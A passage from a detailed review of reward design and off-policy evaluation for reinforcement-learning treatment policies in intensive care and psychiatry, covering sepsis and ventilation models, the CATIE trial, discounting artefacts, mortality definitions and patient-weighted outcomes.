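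EpiCare also shows how a reward can hide a difference that matters to patients. DQN earned a higher average return than IQL, 75.2 against 72.5, but caused 25 adverse events per 10,000 patients against IQL's 22. The counts vary too much between training runs to establish which method is safer, but even a real difference of three events per 10,000 patients would change the average return by at most 0.06 points, although the reward penalises each event as heavily as it rewards a remission.

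### What an invented disease leaves out

Hargrave and colleagues expect real care to be harder than EpiCare, and regard their results as an upper limit on real-world performance. In support of this, CQL's average return fell from about 77 to 60.5 when they made patients differ in how they responded to treatment. But EpiCare is harder than many hospital problems in how quickly the effective sample shrinks. Its 16 treatments are given almost evenly, so two decisions shrink the sample more than 13 decisions do when clinicians agree with the policy 70% of the time.

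EpiCare is also easier than treating sepsis because success depends mainly on recognising the hidden state and hardly at all on planning ahead. CQL did best with a discount factor of zero, which ignores every reward after the current decision, and DQN did best with 0.1. A policy for giving fluids in sepsis has to account for harm that appears days later. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025), which used EpiCare to test another learning method, cautions that the simulator cannot replace clinical validation.

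Other simulators model particular diseases. *DTR-Bench* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) provides four, for chemotherapy, radiotherapy, blood glucose in diabetes, and sepsis. Adding noise and differences between patients reduced the learning algorithms' performance by varying amounts, and some algorithms never settled on a policy. Giving the algorithms a history of observations did not consistently help. These results concern whether an algorithm can find a good policy, and provide little evidence about whether anyone could recognise one from past records.

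*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) makes its simulated sepsis patients more realistic by combining simple equations of physiology with neural networks fitted to MIMIC-III records. The fitted model inherits any confounding in those records, so researchers can generate unconfounded data from the simulator and still learn the wrong treatment effect. The reward is a smoothed version of the SOFA score with a penalty for vasopressor use, and the simulator tracks blood lactate separately as a measure of safety. A policy's true value in MedGym is therefore its value on that reward, for patients who respond as the model predicts.

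### Changing overlap and nothing else

Simpler simulations can isolate the effect of overlap. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) uses a problem with one state and two actions, whose average rewards are 0.425 and 0.575. The recorded policy takes the better action half the time in one version and 15% of the time in the other. Nothing else differs, so any difference in the width of the confidence intervals comes from overlap.

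In theory, the average squared ratio for a policy that always takes the better action is 1/0.5, or 2, in the first version and 1/0.15, or about 6.7, in the second. An estimator that treats decisions separately should therefore have intervals about 1.8 times as wide in the second version, and would need 3.3 times as much data to make them as narrow as in the first. With whole-trajectory weights, that factor of 3.3 applies again at every decision, so after 13 decisions the second version would need about six million times as much data as the first.

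*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) varies the horizon instead. Its simulated programme decides at regular intervals whether to give a family an extra visit. The recorded policy's choice depends only on need, which is recorded on a five-level scale, so there is no unmeasured confounding. That policy visits the neediest group 60% of the time and the least needy 20%. The new policy visits the two neediest groups 90% of the time and the others 10%. These probabilities imply that 500 families would have an effective sample size of about 130 after four decisions, 32 after eight and 2 after 16. The survey tests horizons of up to 64 decisions, which it describes as a statistical stress test.

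### Trials that randomise more than once

A sequentially randomised trial assigns each patient a treatment at random, then randomises again at a later stage, often only if the first treatment has failed. The researchers set the probabilities, so they don't have to estimate the behaviour policy. But the number of patients on each sequence of treatments still falls quickly with each stage. If a trial randomises 1,000 people among three treatments at each of three stages, about 333 receive any given first treatment, 111 any given sequence of two and 37 any given sequence of three.

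If half of the patients on a sequence recover, the recovery rate estimated from 37 patients has a margin of error of 16 percentage points. The margin for the difference between two such sequences is 23 points. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 21,000 people.

More of a trial's patients follow the policy if those who do well stay on their treatment. Suppose half of the patients do well at each stage, and a policy names a first, second and third treatment to try. Of the 333 people who start on the first treatment, 167 stay on it. Randomisation assigns 56 of the rest to the policy's second treatment, and 28 of them stay on it. It then assigns 9 of the other 28 to the third treatment. In total, 204 people receive the care the policy prescribes. The last nine each have nine times the weight of someone who stayed on the first treatment, so the effective sample size is 95. That is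 still small for a trial of 1,000 people, but much better than 37.

### The CATIE schizophrenia trial

CATIE (Clinical Antipsychotic Trials of Intervention Effectiveness) enrolled 1,493 people with schizophrenia at 57 American sites between 2001 and 2004. In *Informing sequential clinical decision-making through reinforcement learning*, Shortreed, Laber and colleagues (2011) learned a treatment policy from the trial's data. Their reward was based on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, a symptom rating on which lower scores are better.

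The trial randomised only some of the treatment decisions. In phase 1, it randomised people among five antipsychotics. According to NIMH (2006), the US institute that funded the trial, 1,052 people stopped their first treatment before 18 months, and 509 of them left the study. The others chose with their doctors between an efficacy pathway (99 people), which compared clozapine with other drugs, and a tolerability pathway (444 people), which compared ziprasidone with other drugs. The trial randomised people within each pathway, with odds that depended on their earlier treatment and, according to *A case study of SMART attributes*, on why they had stopped it. In phase 3, people chose among nine regimens with their doctors (Stroup, Lieberman and colleagues, 2009, *Results of phase 3 of the CATIE schizophrenia trial*).

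A comparison between drugs within a pathway is therefore protected from confounding, but a comparison between pathways is not. People in the efficacy pathway started with worse symptoms, and 86% of them had stopped their first drug because it did not control their symptoms. A policy for everyone who starts treatment also has to cover the people who left, whose later symptom scores are missing. Stroup, Lieberman and colleagues (2006), in *Effectiveness of Olanzapine, Quetiapine, Risperidone, and Ziprasidone in Patients With Chronic Schizophrenia*, found that 87% of those who had stopped their first drug because of side effects entered the tolerability pathway, compared with 18% of those who had decided to stop for themselves. Shortreed and colleagues had to fill in missing data statistically, which relies on assumptions that randomisation does not guarantee.

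The groups were also small. The main analysis of the tolerability pathway covered 333 people. If a switch is defined by only the most recent drug and the new one, each possible switch to ziprasidone had about 45 people on average, and each other switch had about 22. In the efficacy pathway, *CATIE's surprises* lists 49 people on clozapine, 19 on olanzapine, 16 on risperidone and 15 on quetiapine. That averages about 12 people for each switch to clozapine and 6 for each other switch. A policy that also depended on a patient's symptoms would divide these groups further.

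Small groups can still be enough to detect a large effect. NIMH reports that 20 of 45 people stayed on clozapine until the end of the study, compared with 8 of 45 on the other drugs in the efficacy pathway, a difference of 27 percentage points with a margin of about 18. Patients and doctors knew who was taking clozapine, which may have affected decisions to stop. In the tolerability pathway, symptom scores improved by 6.8 points more on olanzapine than on quetiapine, with a margin of about 4.7, and by 5.9 points more than on ziprasidone, with a margin of about 4.1. The trial did not show a clear difference between olanzapine and risperidone. Among the 168 people who had stopped their previous drug because of side effects, it found no significant differences in how long people stayed on each of the four drugs. A policy might still recommend one drug as the best for these people, but the data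 would give little reason to prefer it.

### The best drug depends on the outcome

The trial's main outcome was the time until a person stopped the drug for any reason, which the researchers chose because it combines patients' and clinicians' judgements of benefit and side effects. In the tolerability pathway, the drugs rank differently by this outcome, by weight and by hospitalisation. The weight and hospitalisation figures also include people who joined before ziprasidone became available.

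| Second drug | People in main analysis | Median months until stopping | Hospitalisations per person-year | Average weight change per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risperidone | 69 | 7.0 | 0.40 | negligible |
| Olanzapine | 66 | 6.3 | 0.28 | +1.3 lb |
| Quetiapine | 63 | 4.0 | 0.70 | negligible |
| Ziprasidone | 135 | 2.8 | 0.48 | −1.7 lb |

A reward based on symptom scores alone would favour olanzapine over quetiapine and ziprasidone, and would leave out the drug's effects on weight, cholesterol and triglycerides. For some patients these effects are the main concern. Sixty-one people had gained more than 7% of their body weight in the previous phase. Of those who switched to ziprasidone, 42% lost more than 7%, while none of those who switched to olanzapine did.

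Random assignment makes the comparison fair for every outcome in the table. But neither random assignment nor a larger trial can determine how much weight gain a patient should accept for better symptom control.

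## What goes wrong when survival is the only reward?

Many sepsis researchers avoid trade-offs like the one between weight gain and symptoms by rewarding survival alone. Hospitals record deaths, death is unambiguous, and few outcomes matter more. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) still calls this reward a widely used baseline.

### The case for rewarding survival alone

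Komorowski and colleagues defended 90-day survival as the reward in 2019, arguing that clinicians often balance short-term and long-term goals badly. Doctors commonly give too much fluid to raise blood pressure and urine output, which can harm the organs later. Experienced doctors warn their juniors against "making the numbers look good".

A survival reward also spares researchers a disputed judgement. If they reward a falling SOFA score instead, they have to decide how many points are worth a life, and a bad answer can distort every recommendation. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes survival rewards as simpler and less prone to such errors. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) also favours a reward at the end of treatment, because the outcomes that matter often appear only then.

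Researchers can check a model trained on survival against recorded deaths. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) found that mortality fell steadily as the model's predicted value rose. Komorowski and colleagues used their model to simulate 2.5 million patients under clinicians' treatment, and the simulated mortality was within a tenth of a percentage point of the real figure. Both checks concern treatments that clinicians gave, so they are weak evidence about a new policy. The learned policies of 2018 also undertreated the sickest patients, even though they were trained with a survival reward.

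An algorithm rewarded for survival will find the policy with the best survival if it has enough data, good overlap and an adequate description of the patient. Nanayakkara (2022) accepts that a reward at the end makes sense as a clinical objective, but points out that learning from it requires many samples, and medical researchers have to work with a fixed dataset.

### One outcome for fourteen decisions

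The AI Clinician's data contained about 14 decisions and one outcome for each patient. After a long series of decisions, it is hard to tell which one was responsible for a death or a recovery. *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes this difficulty, which researchers call the credit-assignment problem.

The 13,666 patients in the training set contributed roughly 197,000 decisions. Spread evenly over 750 states and 25 actions, these would average about ten decisions per action in each state. If ten patients received one dose and ten another, and overall mortality was 19%, the difference in mortality would have a margin of error of about 34 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 2,900 patients on each dose. In practice the decisions cluster on common treatments, but the recommended treatments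 are not always common. In 237 of the 750 states, the AI Clinician recommended a treatment that clinicians had chosen no more than 5% of the time, or at most 13 times in a state of average size.

Learning algorithms reduce this problem by passing credit backwards through the states. If a dose tends to move patients into a state from which most people recover, the algorithm credits the dose with the survival rate of everyone who passed through that state, including patients who reached it by other routes. This uses the data far more efficiently than comparing final outcomes, but it depends on each state grouping patients with similar chances of survival.

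Survival can depend more on a patient's underlying health than on the quality of care. Suppose that a single state contains both robust and frail patients, that 95% of the robust ones and 50% of the frail ones survive, and that the dose makes no difference. If seven of the ten patients on one dose happen to be robust, and three of the ten on the other, expected survival is about 82% for the first dose and 64% for the second. More data would even out this chance imbalance. If clinicians could see who was frail and chose the dose accordingly, the imbalance would be confounding, which more data would not remove. *Reinforcement Learning with Heterogeneous Data* (2022) gives the link between mortality and underlying health as one reason to reward changes in health measurements instead.

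A ventilation study shows how strongly a model can tie survival to a few settings. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* (Peine, Hallawa and colleagues, 2021) describes VentAI, a policy trained with a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death. Two patients in the paper, a 46-year-old with end-stage kidney disease and an 82-year-old in a cardiac surgery recovery unit with fluid around the lungs, died within 90 days and so scored −100. The settings that VentAI preferred scored +96 and +98, which implies almost certain survival. But the settings covered only about the first three days of ventilation. The penalty is −100 whatever the cause of death, and either patient could have died later of something that no ventilator setting would have changed.

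Rewarding only survival also reduces the number of patients that an evaluator can use for importance sampling. Gottesman and colleagues contrast sepsis with diabetes, where every glucose reading could provide a reward. If each treatment decision has a 70% chance of agreeing with a deterministic policy, about 2,700 of 3,855 patients could help to estimate a reward given after the first decision, but only 37 could help to estimate a survival reward given after the thirteenth. When survival is the only reward, the evaluator has to match entire sequences of treatment because no earlier result shows whether part of a sequence was working.

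Fitted Q-evaluation does not need matching sequences, but it passes credit backwards as the learning algorithms do. It can therefore repeat their mistake if a state mixes robust and frail patients.

### What discounting does to the objective

A discount factor below 1 keeps the total reward finite in tasks that might never end. Sepsis records end after about three days, so they don't need one, but many studies discount anyway. With the 0.95 that Gottesman and colleagues used for each 4-hour step, the final reward depends on when the record ends:

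| Record ends at | Survival | Death |
|---|---|---|
| Step 5 (20 hours) | +77 | −77 |
| Step 13 (52 hours) | +51 | −51 |
| Step 20 (80 hours) | +36 | −36 |

The objective therefore mixes survival with length of stay. A policy gains more than 40 points by ending a survivor's record at step 5 instead of step 20. It gains the same amount by keeping a dying patient in intensive care until step 20 instead of step 5, even if nothing could have saved the patient.

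The discount depends on the length of the record, not on how long the patient lived. A patient who dies in intensive care after 80 hours therefore scores better (−36) than one who leaves intensive care after 20 hours and dies two months later (−77).

Shorter records can also hide extra deaths. A policy with 21% mortality and records averaging 13 steps is worth about 30. A policy with 28% mortality and records of 8 steps is worth about the same, so shortening the record by 20 hours offsets seven more deaths per 100 patients. A discount of 0.99 weakens the effect, but the same 20 hours would still offset between one and two extra deaths per 100 patients, which is about the size of benefit that a realistic change in treatment might produce.

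These calculations help to identify implausibly high estimates. If nobody died and records lasted 13 steps, the value would be 51. The model's estimate of 70 for its best policy in 2018 therefore implies that nobody would die and that records would shrink to about 7 steps, or 28 hours. (Gottesman and colleagues wrote "less than 6", but their formula gives about 7.) A change in fluid and vasopressor doses could not plausibly do both.

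The same check works for the AI Clinician. In its external test, on 79,073 admissions from the eICU Research Institute database (eRI), Komorowski and colleagues estimated a value of 56.9 for the clinicians and 84.5 for the learned policy. With the hospital mortality of 16.4%, a discount of 0.99 and 18 decisions per patient, the value would be about 57, close to the clinicians' figure. If every patient survived, it would be about 84. The estimate for the learned policy therefore implies almost no deaths, unless it relies mostly on patients with shorter records. If those patients had four decisions each, 84.5 would mean a mortality of about 6%, but patients who leave intensive care that quickly are probably less ill at the start.

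Researchers can avoid the problem by not discounting. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), a simulated benchmark based on the AI Clinician's model, sets the discount factor to 1 and assigns a reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death, so a policy's value is its survival rate. *Robust Real-Time Mortality Prediction in the Intensive Care Unit* (2024) instead assigns 1 for death and interprets the value as the risk of death, from 0% to 100%.

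Sun and Tang did this only for evaluation and kept a discount factor of 0.99 for learning. Because they scored a death as 0, delaying it earned no extra reward, but survival still counted for more in a short record than in a long one. The size of this difference depended on the step size. Survival at the end of an 80-hour record was worth about 45 with 1-hour steps and 90 with 8-hour steps, so the policies they compared were trained on somewhat different objectives.

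Without discounting, a policy that takes three weeks to achieve a given survival rate scores the same as one that takes three days. If length of stay matters, researchers can give it an explicit weight that clinicians can question. Zhao warns that rewarding short stays can encourage premature discharge. A discounted survival reward carries some of the same risk because it implicitly favors shorter stays.

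### Which deaths count?

"Survival" can mean leaving intensive care alive, leaving hospital alive, or being alive on a given day. The choice changes the outcome for many patients, as the figures from the AI Clinician and VentAI studies show:

| Study and database | Died in intensive care | Died in hospital | Died within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Clinician, MIMIC-III | 7.4% | 11.3% | 18.9% |
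| AI Clinician, eRI | 9.8% | 16.4% | not available |
| VentAI, MIMIC-III | not reported | 11.1% | 15.8% |
| VentAI, eICU | not reported | 13.2% | not available |

Among the AI Clinician's MIMIC-III patients who died within 90 days, about 60% died after leaving intensive care. If the reward had counted only deaths in intensive care, nearly 2,000 patients would have scored +100 instead of −100. Sun and Tang measured survival at discharge or at the end of a record lasting at most 80 hours, and found a mortality of 5.9%. Gottesman and colleagues, using the same database, counted deaths within 90 days of admission and found 21%. The two studies selected patients differently, but most of the gap probably comes from the period over which they counted deaths.

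Measuring survival over a different period can reverse a comparison between treatments. Suppose 100 patients receive a generous amount of fluid, and 7 die in hospital and 11 more by day 90. Another 100 receive less fluid, and 10 die in hospital and 5 more by day 90. Generous fluid looks better if only hospital deaths count (7 against 10) but worse at 90 days (18 against 15). These numbers are invented, but the pattern would fit the concern of Komorowski and colleagues that too much fluid helps at first and does harm later.

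Early discharge creates a similar problem. If a policy sends patients home too soon and some die there, a reward based on hospital deaths counts them as successes. The two external databases in the table don't record 90-day deaths, so they can't be used to detect this problem. Both studies trained their policies on 90-day survival in MIMIC-III but had to test them on hospital survival elsewhere. If the ratio of deaths after discharge to hospital deaths were the same in eRI as in MIMIC-III, 90-day mortality in eRI would be about 27%, compared with the 16.4% used in the test.

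*medR* defends the shorter window and uses death in intensive care as the outcome for its survival-only baseline. It argues that an algorithm should be judged only on outcomes it can control. Penalising the algorithm when a patient dies 60 days after discharge might teach it that stabilising and discharging patients is a mistake.

Late deaths unrelated to treatment make learning harder, but if they are equally common under every treatment, they add noise without favouring any of them. At the AI Clinician's mortality rates, detecting a given difference in deaths would take about 50% more patients with a 90-day window than with a hospital window, which is a serious drawback when data are scarce. Leaving out late deaths that treatment did cause is worse, because adding more patients would not correct the error.

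The date from which deaths are counted also matters. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) trained one of its policies to reduce both pain and deaths up to 30 days after discharge. A death 50 days after admission is then counted if the patient was discharged on day 40, but not if the patient was discharged on day 3. A policy that shortens stays also shortens the period in which deaths are counted, so it can appear safer without preventing any deaths. Counting deaths over a fixed period from admission avoids this problem.

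The mortality figures show how many rewards change with the definition, but not how much the recommended treatments would change. Researchers can measure this by retraining the policy with each definition. Zhao recommends making this kind of check a primary analysis. If a small change in the reward substantially changes the policy, Zhao takes that as a sign that the problem is badly specified.

### Deaths after a decision to stop treatment

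Some patients die after they or their families decide, with the clinicians, to stop life support. The record then contains a very sick patient, a vasopressor dose that drops to zero, and a death. An algorithm rewarded only for survival learns from such cases that low doses are dangerous in that state, even if the clinicians stopped the drug because it was no longer helping. It can also count the death against higher doses given earlier in the stay, although the patient might have lived if treatment had continued.

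Decisions to stop treatment may strongly influence what an algorithm learns about withholding it from critically ill patients. Clinicians rarely leave such patients untreated, so even a modest number of these decisions could make up much of the evidence. The few records of very sick people without vasopressors would then mostly show how patients fare when everyone expects them to die.

Peine and colleagues included only patients whose treatment was not withdrawn during the period they studied, which ended 72 hours after ventilation began. This removes the most obvious cases, but if clinicians withdrew treatment on day 5, the patient stayed in the data and the death received a reward of −100.

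Excluding patients for something that happens after treatment starts can also bias the comparison. Suppose a trial randomly assigns 100 patients to each of two treatments. Twenty patients die on the first, 5 of them after withdrawal, and 24 die on the second, 12 of them after withdrawal. If researchers exclude the withdrawals, mortality is 15 out of 95 (16%) on the first treatment and 12 out of 88 (14%) on the second. The second treatment looks safer, although more patients died on it. Random assignment does not prevent this, because a treatment that leaves patients in a worse condition may lead more families to choose withdrawal.

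If hospitals recorded each decision to stop treatment and the reasons for it, researchers could account for those reasons and remove much of the confounding. But the reward would still be −100 when a patient had chosen to die without further life support. A policy that maximises survival would continue treating every such patient who had any chance of living.

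## Which outcomes matter to patients, and can a reward express them?

Many seriously ill patients regard some forms of survival as no better than death. In 2015 and 2016, Emily Rubin, Anna Buehler and Scott Halpern surveyed 180 patients at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania who were 60 or older and had advanced cancer, heart failure or lung disease. The patients rated ten states of health on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death", as Rubin describes in CHIBE's *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*.

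*Worse than death?* (Albert, 2016) reports that more than 60% of patients rated incontinence, being confined to bed and depending on a ventilator as equal to or worse than death. Fewer than 15% gave that rating to using a wheelchair, constant moderate pain or being unable to leave home. According to Live Science's *What's Worse Than Death?*, more than half gave it to constant confusion, living on a feeding tube and needing care all the time. A reward with one penalty for "disability" would treat a wheelchair user and a permanently bedbound patient alike, although most of these patients saw a large difference between the two conditions.

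Rubin cautions against taking the answers literally. Each question described a single problem, which may lead people to overlook the rest of life with it. Most of the patients were also imagining the state, and people often adapt to conditions they once thought intolerable. In interviews reported in SAGE Palliative Medicine (2022), 29 seriously ill older adults living at home described states they considered as bad as death. The most common features of those states were being a burden to loved ones and losing human connection, which intensive-care databases don't record.

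People who have survived intensive care tend to rank survival low. According to *What outcomes should be evaluated in critically ill patients?*, researchers and physicians rated survival the most important outcome after acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, while patients ranked it second from last. *Effects on health-related quality of life of interventions affecting survival* reports that survivors care most about physical, cognitive and mental health and the ability to return to work. But everyone in such a sample has survived, so they may take survival for granted. In the *International Survey to Establish Prioritized Outcomes for Trials* in COVID-19, patients and family members rated death the most important outcome, with a score of 7.5 out of 9, followed by respiratory failure with 6.6. A reward should therefore include survival, but the evidence is against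 making it the only term.

### An agreed list of outcomes

A core outcome set is a short list of outcomes that every trial in a field should report. Kjær, Bruun and Granholm (2024), in *A core outcome set for adult general ICU patients*, condensed 329 published outcomes to 50 and asked Danish patients, relatives, clinicians and researchers to rate them over three rounds. The first round had 249 participants and the last had 202. The participants considered all 50 outcomes important. Panels and a steering committee then reduced the list to six: survival, freedom from life support, freedom from delirium, being out of hospital, health-related quality of life, and cognitive function.

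Panels in 13 other countries reviewed the result. Across these and the Danish panels, 54 of the 217 members were patients and 31 were relatives. The panels agreed unanimously on survival, freedom from life support and quality of life. One panel rejected delirium as too hard to assess, and two wanted "out of hospital" to include a return to the patient's earlier condition. The six outcomes do not include physical function, which *PRACTICE* (Connolly et al., 2024) included in a similar list for rehabilitation trials.

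MIMIC-IV has at least rough data on the first four outcomes. It has no follow-up interviews, so it does not record a patient's quality of life or cognitive function six months later. An algorithm would have no data on these two outcomes to learn from, whatever weight researchers gave them in the reward.

### Two policies that change places

Suppose researchers could measure whether survivors live independently or depend permanently on others for care. In a hypothetical example, 50 of 100 patients treated under an intensive policy recover their independence, 30 survive but depend on others, and 20 die. Under a restrained policy, 66 of 100 recover their independence, 10 survive but depend on others, and 24 die.

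A reward of +100 for survival, whether dependent or independent, and −100 for death gives the intensive policy a value of 60 and the restrained policy 52. The next table shows totals per 100 patients when independent survival instead scores 1, death scores 0, and the score for dependent survival varies.

| Score for dependent survival | Intensive policy | Restrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as good as independence) | 80 | 76 |
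| 0.8 | 74 | 74 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 71 |
| 0 (as bad as death) | 50 | 66 |
| −0.2 (worse than death) | 44 | 64 |

The intensive policy prevents four deaths but leaves 20 more people dependent. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad dependence is. If death scores 0 and independent survival scores 1, the intensive policy ranks higher only when dependent survival scores above 0.8.

Measuring dependence can also reduce the effective sample needed. To estimate the four-point difference in mortality with a 95% margin of error no larger than the difference itself, researchers would need an effective sample of about 820 patients for each policy. For the 16-point difference in independent recovery, they would need about 70. This advantage depends on the policies differing more in disability than in survival, which researchers cannot assume in advance.

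### The judgements inside composite outcomes

Trials in intensive care often combine survival with a count of days, such as ventilator-free days, the number of days, usually out of 28, that a patient was alive and off the ventilator. Patients who die score zero, but so do patients still on a ventilator on day 28, some of whom will later go home. The measure therefore treats death and four weeks of ventilation as equally bad. Rubin's survey gives this only limited support, because its question was about relying on a breathing machine to live, not about a long spell on one followed by recovery.

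The measure also weighs deaths against days on the ventilator. If 80 of 100 patients survive after eight days on a ventilator each, the total is 80 × 20, or 1,600 ventilator-free days. If 76 survive after seven days each, the total is 76 × 21, or 1,596. The totals are almost equal, but few clinicians would accept four more deaths so that each survivor could spend one day less on a ventilator.

Hospital-free days work similarly. *Individualized treatment rule for early steroid use in hospitalized patients* used them to learn from past records which patients with pneumonia should receive steroids. It scored both death in hospital and a stay of 28 days or more as zero. Under this definition, a patient who goes home on day 5 and dies there on day 10 has five hospital-free days, while one who goes home on day 25 and recovers has three.

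Trials calculate hospital-free days differently. *Reporting of Hospital-Free Days As an Outcome Measure in Critical Care Trials* (Shackleton, Vollam and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 110 trials. Thirty-two scored death as 0, three as −1 and one, according to its registration, as +1. Sixteen credited patients with the days they had spent at home before dying, and 57 did not specify a rule for deaths. Thirty-four trials counted days in a nursing home, hospice or rehabilitation centre as hospital-free, 13 did not, and 63 did not specify. If nursing-home days count as hospital-free, a patient who never regains independence can score as well as one who returns home.

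*Remote Monitoring Approaches to Reduce Readmissions After Infection and Sepsis* scored death as −1 so that an early death would never look better than a long hospital stay. That works if the analysis only ranks patients from best to worst, but a reinforcement learning algorithm maximises an average, so the size of the gap matters. With a score of −1, a death is only one day worse than spending the whole 90-day period in hospital, and the algorithm could offset that difference by sending another patient home a day earlier.

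*Reappraisal of ventilator-free days in critical care research* recommends reporting the components of any such composite alongside it. Reporting them would reveal a bad trade-off between them after the analysis, but it would not stop an algorithm from learning one.

Another proposal is to weight each day by quality of life. Auriemma, Butt and colleagues, in *Measuring quality-weighted hospital-free days in acute respiratory failure*, suggested using EQ-5D, a short health questionnaire answered by patients or their representatives. Most members of their panel preferred the weighted days to unweighted days or survival. Converting the questionnaire's answers into a single number requires a value judgement, which varies between populations. In *Does context matter?*, respondents' choices implied that some of the health states EQ-5D can describe are worse than being dead: 15.5% of them in Australia,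 12.2% in the United Kingdom and 5.3% in Ireland. When respondents imagined having three months to live with limited support, the shares rose to 32.5%, 24.6% and 14.7%.

### What a sedation study found after adding deaths to the reward

*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, published in January 2026, examined what happens when a reward leaves out survival. The researchers used 47,144 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV to train two policies that set hourly doses of opioids, propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine. The total reward for a stay, before discounting, was

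$$R = -\,w_{\text{pain}}\,\bar{p} \;-\; w_{\text{death}}\,m$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the patient's average reported pain as a share of the maximum, and $m$ is 1 if the patient died by 30 days after discharge and 0 otherwise. For the pain-only policy, $w_{\text{death}}$ was zero. For the joint policy, it was ten times $w_{\text{pain}}$.

The ratio of ten is a value judgement too. It means that lowering every patient's average pain by a tenth of the scale would make up for one extra death per 100 patients. Because the algorithm discounted rewards by 1% an hour, the effective ratio falls with longer stays. Measured from admission, a death counts about seven times as much as constant maximum pain if the stay lasts three days, but about the same if it lasts 15 days.

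On the test stays, the researchers scored how closely clinicians' doses matched each policy's. Closer agreement with the pain-only policy was associated with higher mortality (a rank correlation of 0.119), while closer agreement with the joint policy was associated with lower mortality (−0.316). Closer agreement with either policy was associated with less pain. Both mortality correlations had p-values below 0.0001, but with about 9,400 test stays, even a correlation of 0.04 would have a p-value that low.

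These correlations do not show that either policy would change mortality, because agreement with a policy also depends on how ill the patient was. The pain-only policy tended to follow the dosing patterns that clinicians used for patients with many other illnesses. The joint policy moved away from those patterns as the number of illnesses rose, recommending less opioid and more sustained propofol. Patients whose treatment closely matched the pain-only policy therefore tended to be sicker than those whose treatment closely matched the joint policy.

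A policy that has no effect on survival can look dangerous if clinicians agree with it mostly for sicker patients, or protective if they agree with it mostly for healthier ones. Suppose 100 patients have many other illnesses and 30% of them die, 100 have few and 5% die, and the choice of doses doesn't affect survival. If clinicians agree with one policy for 80 of the sicker patients and 40 of the healthier ones, mortality is 22% where they agree and 11% where they don't, so the policy looks dangerous. If they agree with another policy for 40 of the sicker patients and 80 of the healthier ones, mortality is 13% where they agree and 24% where they don't, so that policy looks protective.

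The researchers call the findings preliminary and describe them as associations, not causes. They did not use off-policy evaluation, so the study provides no estimate of mortality under either policy. The finding that the two policies differed in how they dosed patients with many illnesses is better supported, but training each policy several times would help separate the effect of the reward from chance differences between training runs.

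### Computing a policy for every weighting

Researchers can postpone choosing weights for the outcomes by working out the best treatment under every possible weighting. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012) developed a method for this in *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions* and illustrated it with symptoms, weight gain and quality of life in schizophrenia. At the last decision, a linear regression predicts each outcome separately for each treatment. With two outcomes, each treatment's combined score plotted against the weight on one outcome is a straight line, so the best treatment changes only where two lines cross. The algorithm finds these crossing points and carries the results back to earlier decisions, so it doesn't have to learn a new policy for every possible weight.

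In the tolerability pathway of the CATIE trial, symptom scores improved by 5.9 points more on olanzapine than on ziprasidone, but average weight change was 3 lb a month higher. If only these two outcomes mattered, olanzapine would be the better choice for anyone who would accept an extra pound a month for about two points of symptom improvement. The margin of error on the symptom difference was 4.1 points, so the true threshold could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 3.3 points, even ignoring uncertainty in the weight figures. Many patients' preferences would fall inside that range, and the trial results cannot show which drug suits those patients better.

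Some treatments can be compared without deciding how much each outcome matters. By the trial's estimates, risperidone did at least as well as quetiapine on time until stopping treatment, hospitalisation and weight change. It is therefore at least as good a choice however a patient weighs those three outcomes, although another side effect could change that.

Bansal and Sharma tested newer methods that take the weights on survival and a short stay as an input, so that a clinician could change them without retraining. They compared three of these methods with three ordinary policies at 11 settings of the weights. They concluded that the best of the newer methods, which uses a type of neural network called a transformer, was a promising replacement for fixed rewards.

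Their results support this less clearly than the conclusion suggests. The transformer scored highest at equal weights under fitted Q-evaluation, but only by 0.575 to 0.571. When survival had at least 80% of the weight, an ordinary policy trained with equal weights scored higher than all three flexible ones. The transformer did better under weighted importance sampling at those weights, but the 95% interval for its estimate widened from 0.015 when only length of stay counted to 0.621 when only survival did.

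For two of the ordinary policies, the weighted importance sampling estimate also stayed the same at all 11 weightings. For a fixed policy, this would require identical estimates for survival and length of stay, to three decimal places. This could happen if one patient who survived and left early held nearly all the importance weight, or if there was an error in the calculation. Bansal and Sharma do not report effective sample sizes, which would help distinguish these explanations.

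### Who should choose the weights?

Zhao recommends that researchers document who chose the objective and whose outcomes count. This matters most when interests differ. A shorter stay saves the hospital money, but the patient may benefit from going home or be harmed by leaving too soon. If the hospital chooses the weight on length of stay, the policy could save the hospital money at the patient's expense and still appear to be a medical recommendation. Zhao also argues against relying on large penalties to rule out treatments that should never be given, because enough reward elsewhere can outweigh any finite penalty. Such treatments should be excluded from the policy's choices.

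The patient has the strongest claim to set the weights for trade-offs between their own outcomes. Answers in Rubin's survey varied widely, so an average would misrepresent many patients. But people in intensive care are often sedated or confused, and their relatives may have to answer for them. Rubin also notes that people may adapt to a disability they once feared, so preferences stated in advance may no longer hold. These are reasons to revisit the weights with patients who recover enough to take part.

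A common weight for disability could also lead the algorithm to give less priority to saving disabled patients, even those who value their lives highly. If dependent survival scores 0.5 for everyone, saving someone who was already dependent before admission gives half the reward of saving someone who was independent. Scoring outcomes against the patient's earlier condition, as two of the core outcome panels wanted for time out of hospital, would reduce this problem.

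Personal weights make evaluation harder if they lead to different policies, because evaluating each policy requires enough patients whose treatment resembled it. But if researchers estimate deaths, dependence and time in hospital separately for each policy, with a margin of error for each estimate, patients and families can apply their own weights to the results without a new evaluation for every patient.

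## Do rewards based on clinical scores or clinicians' judgements work better?

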